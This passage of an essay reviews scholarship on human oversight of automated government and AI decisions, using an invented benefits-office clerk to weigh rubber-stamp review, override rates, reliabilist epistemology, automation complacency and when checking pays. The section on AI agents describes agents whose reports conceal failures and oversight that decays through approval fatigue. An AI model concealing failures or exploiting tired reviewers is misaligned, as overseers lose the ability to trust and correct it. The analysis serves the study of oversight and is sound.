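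Brennan-Marquez and colleagues accept that a person may sometimes present the result of an automated process. Many people would want a person to deliver a grave medical prognosis, however the hospital arrived at it. Similarly, a clerk could explain a refusal to a claimant in person while making clear that the program had decided. The harm comes from the false impression that the clerk decided. They acknowledge that their scheme simplifies how most offices work, because a person's actual influence and apparent influence both come in degrees.

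### Green's two charges against oversight policies

The critics so far mostly object to sham review. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, also doubts that sincere review works much better. Of the 41 policy documents he surveyed from around the world, 20 restricted decisions made solely by automated means, 14 stressed human discretion, and 7 required human involvement to be "meaningful". Legislators have kept writing such rules, and Khan notes that the American trend has continued into 2026.

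Green first argues that people cannot do what these policies ask. He cites research in which people followed bad algorithmic advice and rejected good advice, and explanations of the advice often failed to help. He also finds it contradictory that an agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to check its predictions. He thinks judging the quality of a prediction is harder than making one.

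That is probably true of a score for someone's risk of committing a crime, since the reviewer has nothing to compare it with until years later. It is less convincing for a refusal that one line of a bank statement contradicts. The clerk can spot that mistake even if the program judges claims better than she does overall. Green mentions an exception to his general finding, an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

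The second charge is that oversight policies legitimise systems that agencies should not be using. Green says that if officials want people to override an algorithm because it is inaccurate or ignores something important, they should improve its accuracy or add the missing factor, or else stop using it. His clearest example of this confusion is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 ruling in *State v. Loomis*. The court let judges consult COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. It then upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that he would have received the same one without the score. Green replies that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so one that is not allowed to change any is useless.

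Oversight policies also shift blame down to the people who operate the system. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a mistaken facial recognition match, the three companies behind the system and the city's police chief all blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators should have been more thorough, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they had chosen to use such a system. Better reviewers would not answer this part of his case, because if a use of facial recognition violates people's rights, catching its false matches only makes it harder to oppose.

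The advice to repair the algorithm works only if somebody knows what is wrong with it. The benefits office could correct how its program treats insurance payouts, but only after a clerk, a claimant or an auditor notices the pattern. Some relevant facts also never reach the program in a form it could use. Green's argument is strongest against agencies that already know of serious faults and rely on reviewers to make up for them.

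### Proof before deployment

Green wants an agency to justify both the algorithm and the oversight before it uses either. He does not conclude that governments should remove the reviewers and let algorithms run alone.

The agency would first ask whether the use is one that no government should permit. It would then consider how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm could mostly decide matters that need little discretion. People alone should decide when a matter needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. In mixed cases, people would decide by default, and an algorithm could assist only if rigorous research showed a benefit.

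The agency would have to test any arrangement in which people work with an algorithm. Green suggests laboratory experiments, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would do the job, followed by monitoring after launch. The agency would have to publish its justification, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. He cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's consent to use surveillance technology.

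The benefits office could give its clerks several hundred old claims with known answers, show them the program's verdicts, and compare their accuracy with that of clerks working without it. This would supply the evidence that the legal tests leave out. But a trial may overstate how well the clerks perform, because they know they are being watched and have no queue of claims waiting, which is a good reason for the later monitoring.

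A harder problem is that Green's default exempts unaided human judgement from the same scrutiny. An office whose clerks get 100 claims in 1,000 wrong would keep relying on them while it gathered proof about a program that gets 50 wrong. Green could answer that the office should put these figures in its justification, and he grants that algorithmic advice can make people's predictions more accurate. But delay also harms people, and his proposal gives more weight to the harm from a bad algorithm than to the harm from doing without a good one.

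### AI agents and the decay of oversight

Wagner's reviewers were powerless from the start, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that a reviewer who begins with real power can lose it through the work itself. They write about AI agents, systems that carry out many steps towards a goal with little human direction. If the benefits office replaced its program with an agent that requests missing documents, writes to landlords, updates records and makes payments, the clerk would have to supervise a stream of actions instead of checking one verdict per claim.

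Mitchell and colleagues argue that such systems obstruct oversight. Agents produce plans, messages and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them, and their reports can conceal failures. The overseer is often also the user, who wants the task finished and has to keep granting permission for the next step. After enough requests, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which they call "approval fatigue".

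*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) raises similar concerns about speed and scale, and adds that an emergency stop helps little once an agent has done something irreversible. It also notes that effective oversight may take so many resources that it cancels the benefit of an agent that can work alone.

Mitchell and colleagues also claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". This builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a system does, the less practice its operators get and the worse prepared they are when it fails. A clerk who no longer works through claims herself gradually forgets how to recognise a bad one, and her successor may never learn. The decline could also reinforce itself, because developers often train systems on human approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward confident summaries that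 the next reviewer can approve with even less thought.

This is a position paper, and its evidence for decay is mostly indirect. It draws on older research on automation, users' own reports, and what its authors call initial evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. Evidence about people who supervise agents is only beginning to appear. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) examines the difficulties software developers have when supervising agents and the rules of thumb they use to cope. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers tend to treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do, and to assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Those shortcuts are risky, but they don't show that anyone's skill has declined. To show that, researchers would have to measure how many errors the same reviewers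 catch over months of work.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen. They add that agents are changing too quickly for habits to catch up. They also argue that better explanations and logs won't solve the problem, because a worn-out reviewer can't make use of them. They still want people to oversee agents, but with breaks, rotation and regular practice at doing the work unaided.

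### What a low override rate can hide

Wagner's last criterion is the weakest. It treats rare disagreement with the program as a sign that the reviewer is powerless, but a diligent clerk would also rarely disagree with an accurate program.

The override rate combines three quantities. If *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *F* the false approval rate and *C* the correct approval rate, then:

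override rate = *e* × (1 − *F*) + (1 − *e*) × (1 − *C*)

An office that knows only the override rate cannot work out the other three. In the invented cases below, each clerk changes 20 of 1,000 verdicts, an override rate of 2%.

| Clerk and program | Wrong verdicts from the program | Wrong verdicts changed | Right verdicts changed | Wrong decisions issued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful clerk, accurate program | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
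| Hurried clerk, poor program | 100 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Clerk who changes verdicts at random, poor program | 100 | 2 | 18 | 116 |

Wagner's criterion does not distinguish the careful clerk, who removes every error, from the clerk who guesses and leaves the office worse off than it would be with the program alone. Wagner presents it as one of seven signs, so he need not condemn the careful clerk because of it, but an inspector who relied on it alone would.

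A minimum override rate would make matters worse, because clerks using an accurate program would have to change correct verdicts to reach it. As Green points out, requiring frequent disagreement helps only if people disagree when the program is wrong.

A better test is whether the clerk would have disagreed if the verdict had been wrong. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for disagreement that declines over time, and for review times that fall while approvals hold steady or that don't lengthen as the work becomes more complex. All of these signs can have innocent explanations. An experienced clerk reads faster, and disagreement should decline if the program has improved.

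Their suggestion of planting known errors is more direct. If the office slips verdicts it knows are wrong into the clerk's queue, the share she approves estimates her false approval rate. It should also plant verdicts it knows are right, to see how many she rejects. The results don't explain why she missed an error, but the office can investigate by changing her conditions. If the sceptic with five seconds catches most planted errors when given ten minutes, lack of time was the obstacle and his usual job is quasi-automated. If a clerk misses them despite having ten minutes and every document, the office should look at her training and how far she trusts the program.

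The planted errors have to resemble the mistakes the program makes, or the clerk will pass a test that has little to do with her work. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to rate performance. Clerks would then have a reason to look for the planted claims and hurry through the real ones.

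## The view that a belief taken from a reliable machine is justified without a check

According to Goldman's process reliabilism, whether a belief is justified depends on how reliable the process behind it is. Suppose the clerk reads "refuse" on her screen, believes that the claimant is not entitled to the benefit, and confirms the verdict without opening the file. If the program is accurate enough, her belief may already be justified. This gives a reason to disagree with both defenders and critics of human review, who treat an unread file as a weakness in any resulting belief about the claim.

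The clerk formed her belief by reading the verdict and accepting it. As long as she reads the screen correctly, beliefs formed this way are true as often as the program is right, which in the earlier example was on 950 claims out of 1,000. If 95% is high enough, every belief she forms this way is justified, including the 50 false ones. Most reliabilists accept that a belief can be justified and false, as Beddor (2026) notes in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*.

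Skipping the check doesn't count against the clerk's belief, because the check had no part in producing that belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Arthur, who has justified beliefs from which a conclusion follows but reaches it by wishful thinking. His conclusion is unjustified, because his good reasons did not cause him to believe it. By the same principle, opening the bank statement doesn't help justify a clerk's belief if she then copies the machine's verdict regardless. If the process she did use is reliable, her belief is no less justified when she leaves the statement closed.

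Reliabilism breaks with an older tradition in which justification depends on what a person can find by examining her own mind. Suppose two clerks have the same training and the same confidence in their programs, but one program is accurate and the other is poor, and neither clerk can tell which she has. For a reliabilist, only the clerk with the accurate program has justified beliefs. Beddor acknowledges that this makes justification partly a matter of luck.

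The main rival theory is evidentialism, on which a belief is justified if the believer's total evidence supports it. An evidentialist could also count an idle clerk's belief as justified if she knew that her program had a good record, because the record is evidence. The two theories differ on whether a clerk's belief is justified when she copies an accurate program's output without knowing anything about its record.

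### Believing a machine and believing a person

We already rely on doctors, lawyers and auditors, often without understanding their reasons, as Lange (2025) observes in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. A patient doesn't have to repeat a good doctor's tests before believing the diagnosis. If the doctor's reliability can justify the patient's belief, a reliabilist can ask why the program's reliability can't justify the clerk's belief.

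Some philosophers hold that an epistemic authority, meaning a source much better placed than someone else to know about a subject, must have beliefs and be able to give reasons for them. Unlike a doctor, a program may be unable to do either. Lange rejects these requirements because he finds it intuitively compelling that some AI systems already serve as authorities. That won't persuade anyone who lacks the intuition, but thermometers support the same conclusion. A thermometer has no beliefs, yet someone who reads a good one has a justified belief about the temperature.

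The comparison with doctors is weaker in other respects. A patient can ask the doctor to explain the diagnosis, and may notice if the doctor hesitates or says something inconsistent. Lange argues that AI systems lack such signs of failure, so a user may find it harder to tell when a generally reliable system has got a particular case wrong. The clerk, unlike the patient, is also employed to check the advice.

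### Reliability without reasons

In 1980 the philosopher Laurence BonJour challenged reliabilism with an imaginary clairvoyant called Norman, whose case the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. Norman's clairvoyance is perfectly reliable, but he has no evidence that he has such a power or that anyone could. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York City. His belief came from a reliable process, so reliabilism seems to count it as justified, but BonJour thought it plainly was not. A clerk on her first day is in a similar position if she believes the program's verdicts when nobody has told her anything about it.

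Goldman later replied that people judge whether a belief is justified by consulting mental lists of processes they consider reliable or unreliable, which they build from track records they have observed. Clairvoyance resembles processes on most people's list of unreliable ones, so they call Norman's belief unjustified even when told that his power works. On this account, people will call the new clerk's belief justified if their own experience has taught them to trust office software. The theory explains how others would judge her, but it doesn't give her a reason to offer a claimant who asks why she believed the program.

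Another reply, from Jack Lyons, adds the condition that a belief that doesn't come from inference must come from a system, such as sight, that people develop through a combination of learning and innate constraints. Norman's belief fails this condition if he acquired his power through some recent accident. The condition doesn't settle the clerk's case, because she probably infers from the word on her screen that the claim is bad.

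### Judging a program from outside

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) developed computational reliabilism, a version of reliabilism for computers that does require reasons. They wrote about computer simulations but thought that much of the theory could extend to other uses of computers.

Durán and Formanek started from what the philosopher Paul Humphreys called epistemic opacity. A process is opaque to a person if she does not know all the steps that matter to whether its result is justified. A computer may run the steps too fast for her to see, or there may be too many for her to check even if she could see them all. If justification required inspecting every step, she could never be justified in believing the result of a large simulation. Durán and Formanek reply that her belief is justified if the simulation is reliable, and that people can establish its reliability without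 following its steps. In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) therefore presents the theory as an alternative to justifying outputs by revealing how an algorithm works inside.

Goldman's theory doesn't require anyone to know that a process is reliable. Durán and Formanek object that it therefore cannot explain why scientists put so much effort into testing their simulations. They require a scientist who relies on a test to have reasons for thinking the test is reliable. Those reasons may depend on other methods that also need support, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain ends.

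They list four sources of evidence that a computer process is reliable. The strongest is verification and validation. Verification means checking that the code correctly implements the model its designers intended, for instance that the benefits program applies the income limit in the regulations. Validation means comparing results with the world, for instance by running the program on old claims whose correct answers the office has established.

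Robustness analysis means checking whether models built in different ways give the same result. Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of an epidemic, one of individual Italians and one of movement between populations. The researchers treated agreement between the simulations as a sign that both were reliable. Two benefits programs could similarly support each other, unless both had learned the same mistake from the same past decisions.

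The other sources are a history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and expert knowledge, which is weak evidence on its own because an expert's opinion may be idiosyncratic. Durán and Formanek do not measure how much reliability each source provides, so an office that had some of this evidence would still have to decide whether it had enough.

Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* later sorted such evidence into three types of "reliability indicator". The first concerns technical performance, such as accuracy and tolerance of new conditions. The second concerns the concepts and theories built into the algorithm. The third concerns how scientists and the public come to accept or reject an algorithm through debate, trials and attempts to replicate its results.

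A high score on one type may not be enough to show that a machine is reliable. Durán discusses a neural network that two researchers trained to identify criminals from photographs of their faces, with a claimed accuracy of about 95%. The figure came almost entirely from matching facial traits between the training and test photographs, and no theory of what leads to crime supported it. Durán therefore considers accuracy the wrong basis for calling the network reliable. The benefits program in the earlier example has the same accuracy, so its office would also need to show that the program assesses entitlement, not just how closely a claimant resembles people whom clerks refused in the past.

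### Rare but serious errors

Humphreys objects to reliabilism about algorithms because a count of correct outputs leaves out how bad the incorrect ones are. Durán illustrates this with a face recognition system that has an excellent record but places an innocent person at a crime scene. One such error hardly changes the ratio of correct to incorrect outputs, yet Humphreys thinks it can be reason enough to stop calling the system reliable. A real case is the Ariane 5 rocket, which failed about 37 seconds after launch. Its navigation software, reused from Ariane 4, had worked on every earlier occasion, but this time a velocity was too large for the format used to store it.

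Durán answers that the right response to an error depends on its cause. If the error disappears when someone runs the same case again, it was probably random, and users may keep their view of the system. If it recurs, the system has a fault. When conditions have changed, as they did when people began wearing masks in front of face recognition cameras, users should suspend their trust until the old conditions return or someone adapts the system. If a new, better indicator undermines the one they relied on, they must revise their belief.

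These replies are harder to apply when nobody knew what to test for. NarxCare, an American system that monitors patients' prescriptions, wrongly flagged a woman for misusing drugs because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Durán proposes that doctors and scientists scrutinise and debate the system's outputs, including by cross-checking a patient's medical history. He accepts that cross-checking every output would defeat the purpose of using an algorithm, so he reserves it for critical cases, such as when the system flags a patient.

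This concession means that some of the human review the reliabilist argument seemed to make unnecessary is still needed. The benefits program's mistake about insurance payouts resembles NarxCare's mistake about pets. Running the claim again would produce the same wrong refusal, and the office would learn of the fault only if someone compared the verdict with the documents. A single clerk can hold justified beliefs without checking, but if no clerk checks, the office may go on calling the program reliable when it no longer is.

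### The user and the stakes

Schmidt and Blatt's main objection in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (2026) is that computational reliabilism assesses the computer by itself, although a belief also depends on the person who reads the output. Suppose a robot's screen labels an object "door, 100%". A novice may conclude beyond reasonable doubt that it is a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more cautious. Schmidt and Blatt therefore distinguish computer reliability, which is how well the outputs match the facts, from human-computer reliability, which is how well people form true beliefs from those outputs.

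The two can differ in the benefits office. If the program refuses a claim because the claimant's income is above the limit, the verdict may be right, but a clerk who infers that the claimant lied about her income may be wrong. The program's accuracy doesn't support that further belief. A clerk who believes only the verdict avoids this problem, so the objection limits the reliabilist argument without refuting it. Durán agrees that the process includes the wider setting in which people design, use and maintain an algorithm, though Schmidt and Blatt reply that he doesn't work out the consequences.

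They also argue that the required reliability rises with the moral stakes. They adapt a well-known philosophical example. A man drives past a crowded bank on Friday and remembers that it opens on Saturdays. If missing the deposit would cost him a small fine, we may say he knows the bank will be open tomorrow. If missing it would be disastrous, many people would say he doesn't know until he has checked the current hours. By this reasoning, a program that is right 95% of the time might be reliable enough to decide which claims a clerk reads first, but not whether a tenant loses her rent money.

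Some philosophers deny that stakes affect justification. On their view, the clerk's belief is equally justified in both cases, but she has more reason to check before acting on it when a mistake could make someone lose their home. The disagreement makes little practical difference to the tenant, since on either view the clerk may have to open the file.

Schmidt and Blatt also require people to have reasons for trusting a system in order to use it responsibly. A reliabilist could object that few people can prove their memory is reliable, yet many of their recollections are justified. The requirement is more plausible for an official who must defend a decision than for everyone who believes something. Schmidt and Blatt can accept this, because they treat computational reliabilism mainly as a guide for people deciding which systems to trust.

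Most users cannot assess a complex system, so Schmidt and Blatt want them to rely on certifiers, independent institutions that test systems against recognised standards. The developer would give the certifier a "construction model", a list of the system's main parts, design choices, foreseeable problems and the steps taken to reduce them. The certifier would also examine how people use the system. For example, a rescue robot draws radiation maps for police officers. The maps show radiation only from solid objects, so an officer who doesn't know this could misread a map of a contaminated laboratory. Certification would therefore have to cover the officer's training.

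A certificate could also help a claimant who has no way to watch the clerk. If independent testers had measured how often the program and its users reached correct decisions, the claimant would learn more from their findings than from the signature of a clerk who may not have looked. But a certificate can be as uninformative as a signature if the certifier tests carelessly. Schmidt and Blatt respond by requiring experts to constantly scrutinize certifiers, which again depends on someone doing the checking.

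### One reason among others

On the view Lange calls AI preemptionism, a user of an accurate machine should replace her own reasons with its output. The argument for this view relies on track records. In the earlier example, the program was right on 95 of the 140 claims on which it and the clerk disagreed, so the clerk would do better by always copying it than by always following her own judgement.

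Lange rejects preemptionism in favour of a total evidence view, on which the output is a weighty reason that the user adds to the reasons she already has. Even a very good authority may overlook something that a less expert person knows. Users may also come to think that an opaque system with a good record has already considered everything they could tell it. And if a doctor replaces her own reasoning with a diagnosis without an explanation, she no longer has any medical reasons for what she believes.

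Adding reasons could help. Suppose that in 20 of the 140 disagreements the program has mistaken a one-off insurance payout for monthly income. A clerk who overrules the program only on those 20 claims leaves 30 wrong decisions instead of 50. She is still less accurate than the program overall, but on these claims the bank statement gives her a reason to overrule it that its general record does not outweigh.

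Lange would have a user defer by default but withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which testers have validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not consider.

These conditions protect a clerk who knows about a problem, but they do less to make her look for one. If she has not opened the bank statement, she has no contrary reasons and may defer. Lange expects users to stay active enough to notice when a condition applies, but the conditions do not specify how much of a file a user must read. The total evidence view therefore permits many unchecked beliefs, provided the system deserves its authority. Lange thinks few current systems deserve it, because their operators would need to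 show sustained accuracy, keep checking it, and give users a way to notice when they should stop deferring. He mentions that some medical imaging systems come close, having passed rigorous clinical tests and letting doctors question unusual results.

### The duty to exercise judgement

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that a person can hold a belief that is probably true and well supported and still have failed someone. Their argument concerns strong automation bias, in which a reviewer sees contrary evidence and follows the machine anyway. They draw on the debate over autonomous weapons, where critics hold that a machine should not decide to kill because it cannot appreciate the worth of a human life. On this view, a person should be involved so that someone exercises moral judgement about the people affected. Jovchevski and colleagues extend the duty to exercise this judgement to other decisions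 that could gravely harm someone's well-being.

The duty concerns the kind of reason a reviewer can give. Reasons about the case itself, such as what the bank statement shows, are first-order reasons. The program's good record is a second-order reason, because it bears on whether to trust the program but isn't evidence about this claimant in particular. A clerk who saw the single payout and confirmed the refusal because the program is usually right has replaced first-order reasons with a second-order one. Jovchevski and colleagues think this is not enough when someone's fundamental interests are at stake. She may still follow the program, but only after reflecting critically on the decision. They also suggest that an error caused by such deference is morally worse than the same error made by a system that people had openly authorised to decide alone.

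A reliabilist can answer that second-order reasons, such as a program's track record, are often excellent reasons for belief. If the program is right in most disagreements, a clerk who always insists on her own reading will wrong more claimants than one who defers. This answer is persuasive about what a clerk should believe, but it gives the office no reason to employ her as a reviewer, because a clerk who defers to the program even when the file contradicts its output cannot catch its errors.

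### Three separate questions

Much of this disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: whether a belief is likely to be true, whether the reviewer is entitled to hold it, and whether she did her job. The answers can differ for the same reviewer. In the table, the reviewer is a clerk whose job is to read each file and judge the claim.

| Clerk | Is her belief likely to be true? | Is she entitled to hold it? | Did she do her job? |
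|---|---|---|---|
| Copies an accurate program and knows its test results | Yes | Yes, unless the stakes demand more | No |
| Copies an accurate program and knows nothing about it | Yes | Disputed: the process is reliable, but she has no reasons to give | No |
| Copies a poor program that her manager has convincingly described as accurate | No | Disputed: she has reasons, but the process is unreliable | No |
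| Reads every file with care, but expert forgeries usually deceive her | No | Disputed: her evidence is good, but it usually misleads her | Yes |

A sceptical reviewer who has five seconds per claim doesn't fit in the table, because he holds no belief that he could be entitled to. The office has also given him too little time to do his job.

Each question also needs different evidence. To find out whether beliefs taken from the program are likely to be true, the office must compare the program's verdicts with correct answers. To find out whether a clerk is entitled to hold those beliefs, it must at least consider what she knows about the program and how much harm a mistake would do. To find out whether she did her job, it must look at how she handled the file, because the program's test results cannot show whether she read it.

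The office tells claimants by letter that a member of staff has reviewed the decision. Many readers will take this as a reason to think the decision is correct, although it only means that a review took place. If the office relies on the program's track record, it could instead give the program's error rate in independent tests and say that nobody read the file.

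## The view that deferring to a usually correct machine is rational, not biased

A clerk who rarely opens a file may be using her time well if the program rarely errs. On this view, researchers who look only at the errors she let through may call her biased even though she acted reasonably.

### What a missed error proves

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how people supervise machines, argued in 2000 that researchers cannot show that someone was complacent without first establishing how much checking would have been optimal. A person monitoring several things can look at only one at a time, so she will miss some faults even if she divides her attention optimally.

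Suppose the clerk has time to open 100 of 1,000 files, the program is wrong on 50, and nothing on the screen shows which. On average she will open 5 of the wrong ones and let 45 through. Nobody could have done better in the time she had, so before calling her complacent, an investigator who later finds one of the 45 would have to show that she had time to open more files or a way to choose them better. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes Moray and Inagaki's warning that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

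In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson tried to supply the missing standard. They modelled a flight simulation in which people had several tasks, one of them automated, and assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention. When they applied the model to data from earlier experiments, they found that people with constantly reliable automation had monitored it in a way that carried a high penalty. However, these people's monitoring became more efficient over time, which Bagheri and Jamieson consider inconsistent with complacency. The result gives some support to both sides, because these people monitored poorly overall but were improving.

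Innes-Jones (2012) notes in *Complacency as a Causal Factor in Accidents* that Parasuraman and Manzey's working definition of complacency requires monitoring that falls below "some optimum" and has an observable effect on performance. She points out that this limits the term to cases where somebody knows the optimum. Under this definition, an office that has never worked out how many files its clerks should open has no basis for calling them complacent.

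### Complacency as a label

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, object to the concept of complacency itself. They call it a folk model, an everyday idea that seems to explain something but only substitutes one label for another. If a manager says that the clerk missed the insurance payout because she was complacent, and his only evidence of complacency is that she missed it, his explanation is circular.

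They also argue that folk models cannot be falsified. The manager could call a clerk complacent for opening few files, and say the same of a colleague who opened many and still missed an error, so no behaviour would count against the diagnosis. Finally, they object that people apply such ideas to situations they were never meant to cover. Innes-Jones gives the example of an investigator who might call a builder without a hard hat complacent, based on research about people monitoring automated systems.

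According to Aerossurance, British railway investigators who examined accidents and near misses involving track workers back to 2005 classed "complacency and over familiarity" as a factor in 75% of them. Aerossurance warns that the term may have been a convenient label. Even if every classification was fair, we can't tell from the figure whether the workers were distracted, misjudged the danger, or knew about it and accepted it, and each of these would need a different remedy.

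Dekker and Hollnagel want researchers to focus on what people do and put less weight on states of mind that can only be inferred. Defining complacency as checking less often than the real error rate requires partly does this, because an observer can count a clerk's checks and could find that the clerk checks often enough. The definition still doesn't explain why someone checks too little.

### When a check pays

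A simple rule gives one standard for how much checking is enough. Let *p* be the machine's accuracy, *d* the chance that a check finds an error if there is one, *L* the loss from a missed error, and *c* the cost of checking. A check pays when:

(1 − *p*) × *d* × *L* > *c*

A check is worthwhile when it saves more time on average than it takes. Suppose a clerk takes 5 minutes to open a file and check the program's decision, she finds 70% of the errors in the files she opens, and undoing a wrong decision later takes the office 200 minutes. If the program is right 90% of the time, a check saves 0.10 × 0.7 × 200 = 14 minutes on average, so she should check. If it is right 99% of the time, a check saves only 1.4 minutes, so she should not. The break-even point is an accuracy of about 96.4%.

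| Program's accuracy | Average minutes saved by a check | Is it worth 5 minutes? | Wrong decisions per 1,000 if the clerk follows the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 14 | Yes | 30 |
| 96% | 5.6 | Yes | 12 |
| 97% | 4.2 | No | 30 |
| 99% | 1.4 | No | 10 |

Improving the program can therefore lead to more wrong decisions. When its accuracy rises from 96% to 97%, a clerk who follows the rule stops checking, and wrong decisions rise from 12 to 30 per 1,000. The office still gains by its own count, because it saves 5,000 minutes of checking and loses 3,600 minutes to the extra errors, but the claimants who receive those wrong decisions do not benefit from the time saved.

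*Counting the Bandages* (2026) models a reviewer who knows a machine's error rate and uses it to decide how long to check the output. It predicts that, as long as the error rate stays above a certain threshold, improving the machine will save her time but not reduce the errors that get past her. She checks for less time after each improvement, until she stops checking altogether. This would follow if, for example, each extra minute of checking removed the same fraction of the remaining errors. The paper tests some of its predictions on AI reviewers, which is at best indirect evidence about people.

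### What the simple rule leaves out

The rule leaves out correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Suppose each of these also loses 200 minutes. With a program that is right 95% of the time, a check saves an average of 7 minutes per claim and seems worth making. But if the clerk wrongly overturns just 2% of the right verdicts she checks, she loses an average of 3.8 minutes per claim. The benefit falls to 3.2 minutes, which is less than the time the check takes. If she overturns 10% of right verdicts, checking does more harm than good even with the 90% program, and would do so even if it took no time.

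According to Medical Economics, an essay in *JAMA* argues that where AI alone consistently outperforms people alone, it also outperforms people working with AI. If so, the case for deferring to a good machine is stronger, because a doctor who overrules it may do more harm than one who accepts its output.

The rule also treats *d* as fixed, but rare errors are especially hard to spot. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) concludes that verifying a highly accurate machine can therefore require more resources as the machine improves. If the clerk finds only 40% of errors when they fall to 1 in 100, a check saves her 0.8 minutes instead of 1.4.

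A single accuracy figure can also hide a group of claims that a clerk ought to check. Suppose the program is wrong on 10 of 1,000 claims, and 8 of those 10 are among the 20 claims that mention a one-off insurance payout. Checking one of those 20 saves an average of 56 minutes, while checking any other claim saves less than half a minute. A clerk who knows this should check only those 20. She would be checking just 2% of the claims, but a colleague who checked none could not justify that with the same figures.

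### Whether reviewers weigh costs this way

There is some evidence that people adjust how closely they check to the effort required and the stakes. The users interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said they checked AI outputs more or less closely depending on the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. The paper concludes that users often checked less because the benefit seemed too small for the time and effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that users defer more as an output becomes harder to verify. The rule predicts this too, since a harder check takes more effort and may also be less likely to find the error.

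*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes experiments that also support this view, in which people engaged more with an AI's output when it was easier to verify or when the consequences of an error were more salient. The paper argues that shallow review becomes "the rational response" when a missed defect feels remote, even for someone who intends to be careful.

These findings show that people respond to incentives in the right direction, but not that they check the right amount. A clerk might open twice as many files when the stakes double and still open far too few in both cases. In interviews, people can also describe a habit as a choice after the fact. One user in *Looks Fine to Me* became more careful only after an AI cited an article that did not exist, which the user said "snapped me out of it". Learning from a mistake is reasonable, but the remark suggests that until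 then the user had not been weighing whether checking was worth the effort.

To apply the rule, a reviewer also has to know how accurate the machine is. Innes-Jones describes reduced monitoring as a calculated decision, with the operator weighing a lower workload against the risk that the automation will fail. But she stresses that people act on the risk they perceive, which may differ greatly from the real one. In one of the railway near misses, a team had walked back from their work site unharmed while trains were still running, so they assumed they could do the same after lunch.

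A clerk can make a similar mistake. If she opens 20 files and finds no errors, she may conclude that the program hardly ever makes any. But if the program is wrong one time in ten and she finds only 70% of the errors in the files she opens, she would still find none in 20 files almost a quarter of the time. She learns even less from the files she doesn't open, since a wrong refusal that nobody challenges looks the same to her as a right one.

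*Counting the Bandages* calculates the loss from such misjudgements. If a reviewer believes that a machine's error rate is 1/*m* of its true value, her extra loss is proportional to *m* − 1 − ln *m*, as long as she still does some checking. Underestimating the error rate by a factor of four causes about two and a half times as much extra loss as overestimating it by the same factor. A clerk who is unsure of the program's accuracy should therefore lean towards checking too much.

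Some checks are also worth making for what the user learns about the machine. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models when a user should stop an AI agent to confirm its work. It argues that, as errors become rare, checking matters less for catching them and more for keeping the user's trust at the right level. The simple rule leaves out this benefit, so a clerk following it would stop checking a program that is right 99% of the time.

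### Wrong advice from a person

In a 2026 comment on a trial in which physicians received wrong AI advice, Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Shimizu argue that wrong advice harms reasoning whoever gives it, so the harm done by wrong AI advice need not show any special tendency to believe machines. If a reviewer does worse after seeing a machine's wrong answer than she would have done alone, a colleague's wrong answer might have misled her just as badly.

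This is a good objection to studies that compare wrong machine advice only with correct advice or no advice. It doesn't show that the physicians reasoned well, since following a colleague's bad suggestion is also a mistake. Nor does it rule out automation bias as usually defined, because a clerk who follows the program's cue instead of seeking other evidence fits the definition even if she would have followed her supervisor just as readily. Her approval is equally poor evidence that a verdict is right in either case. But the comment does undermine the idea that the solution must be to change how people feel about machines.

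### Who bears the loss

The rule compares the effort of checking with the loss from a missed error as though both fell on the same person. In the benefits office, the clerk spends the 5 minutes, while the office and the claimant suffer most of the loss. If a missed error leads only to a 10-minute talk with her manager, a check on the 90% program saves her an average of 0.7 minutes. She is then rational, in the narrow sense, to leave every file closed, even though the office would gain if she opened them all.

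Counting the claimant's loss, however, favors checking. If a wrong refusal could lead to a tenant losing her home, and we treat that loss as equivalent to 2,000 minutes, then a check on the 99% program is worth 14 minutes and the clerk should make it. People will disagree about how to express a lost home in minutes, but leaving it out of the calculation values it at zero.

Paying clerks to care about errors may be expensive. *Flow-by-Flow* cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon, who found that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as an AI becomes more accurate. The office might also have discouraged checking by setting a quota so high that each file a clerk opens puts her behind. Not checking would then be a sensible response to a badly designed job. Moray and Inagaki suspected the same of many operators whom others call complacent.

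### Evidence already in hand

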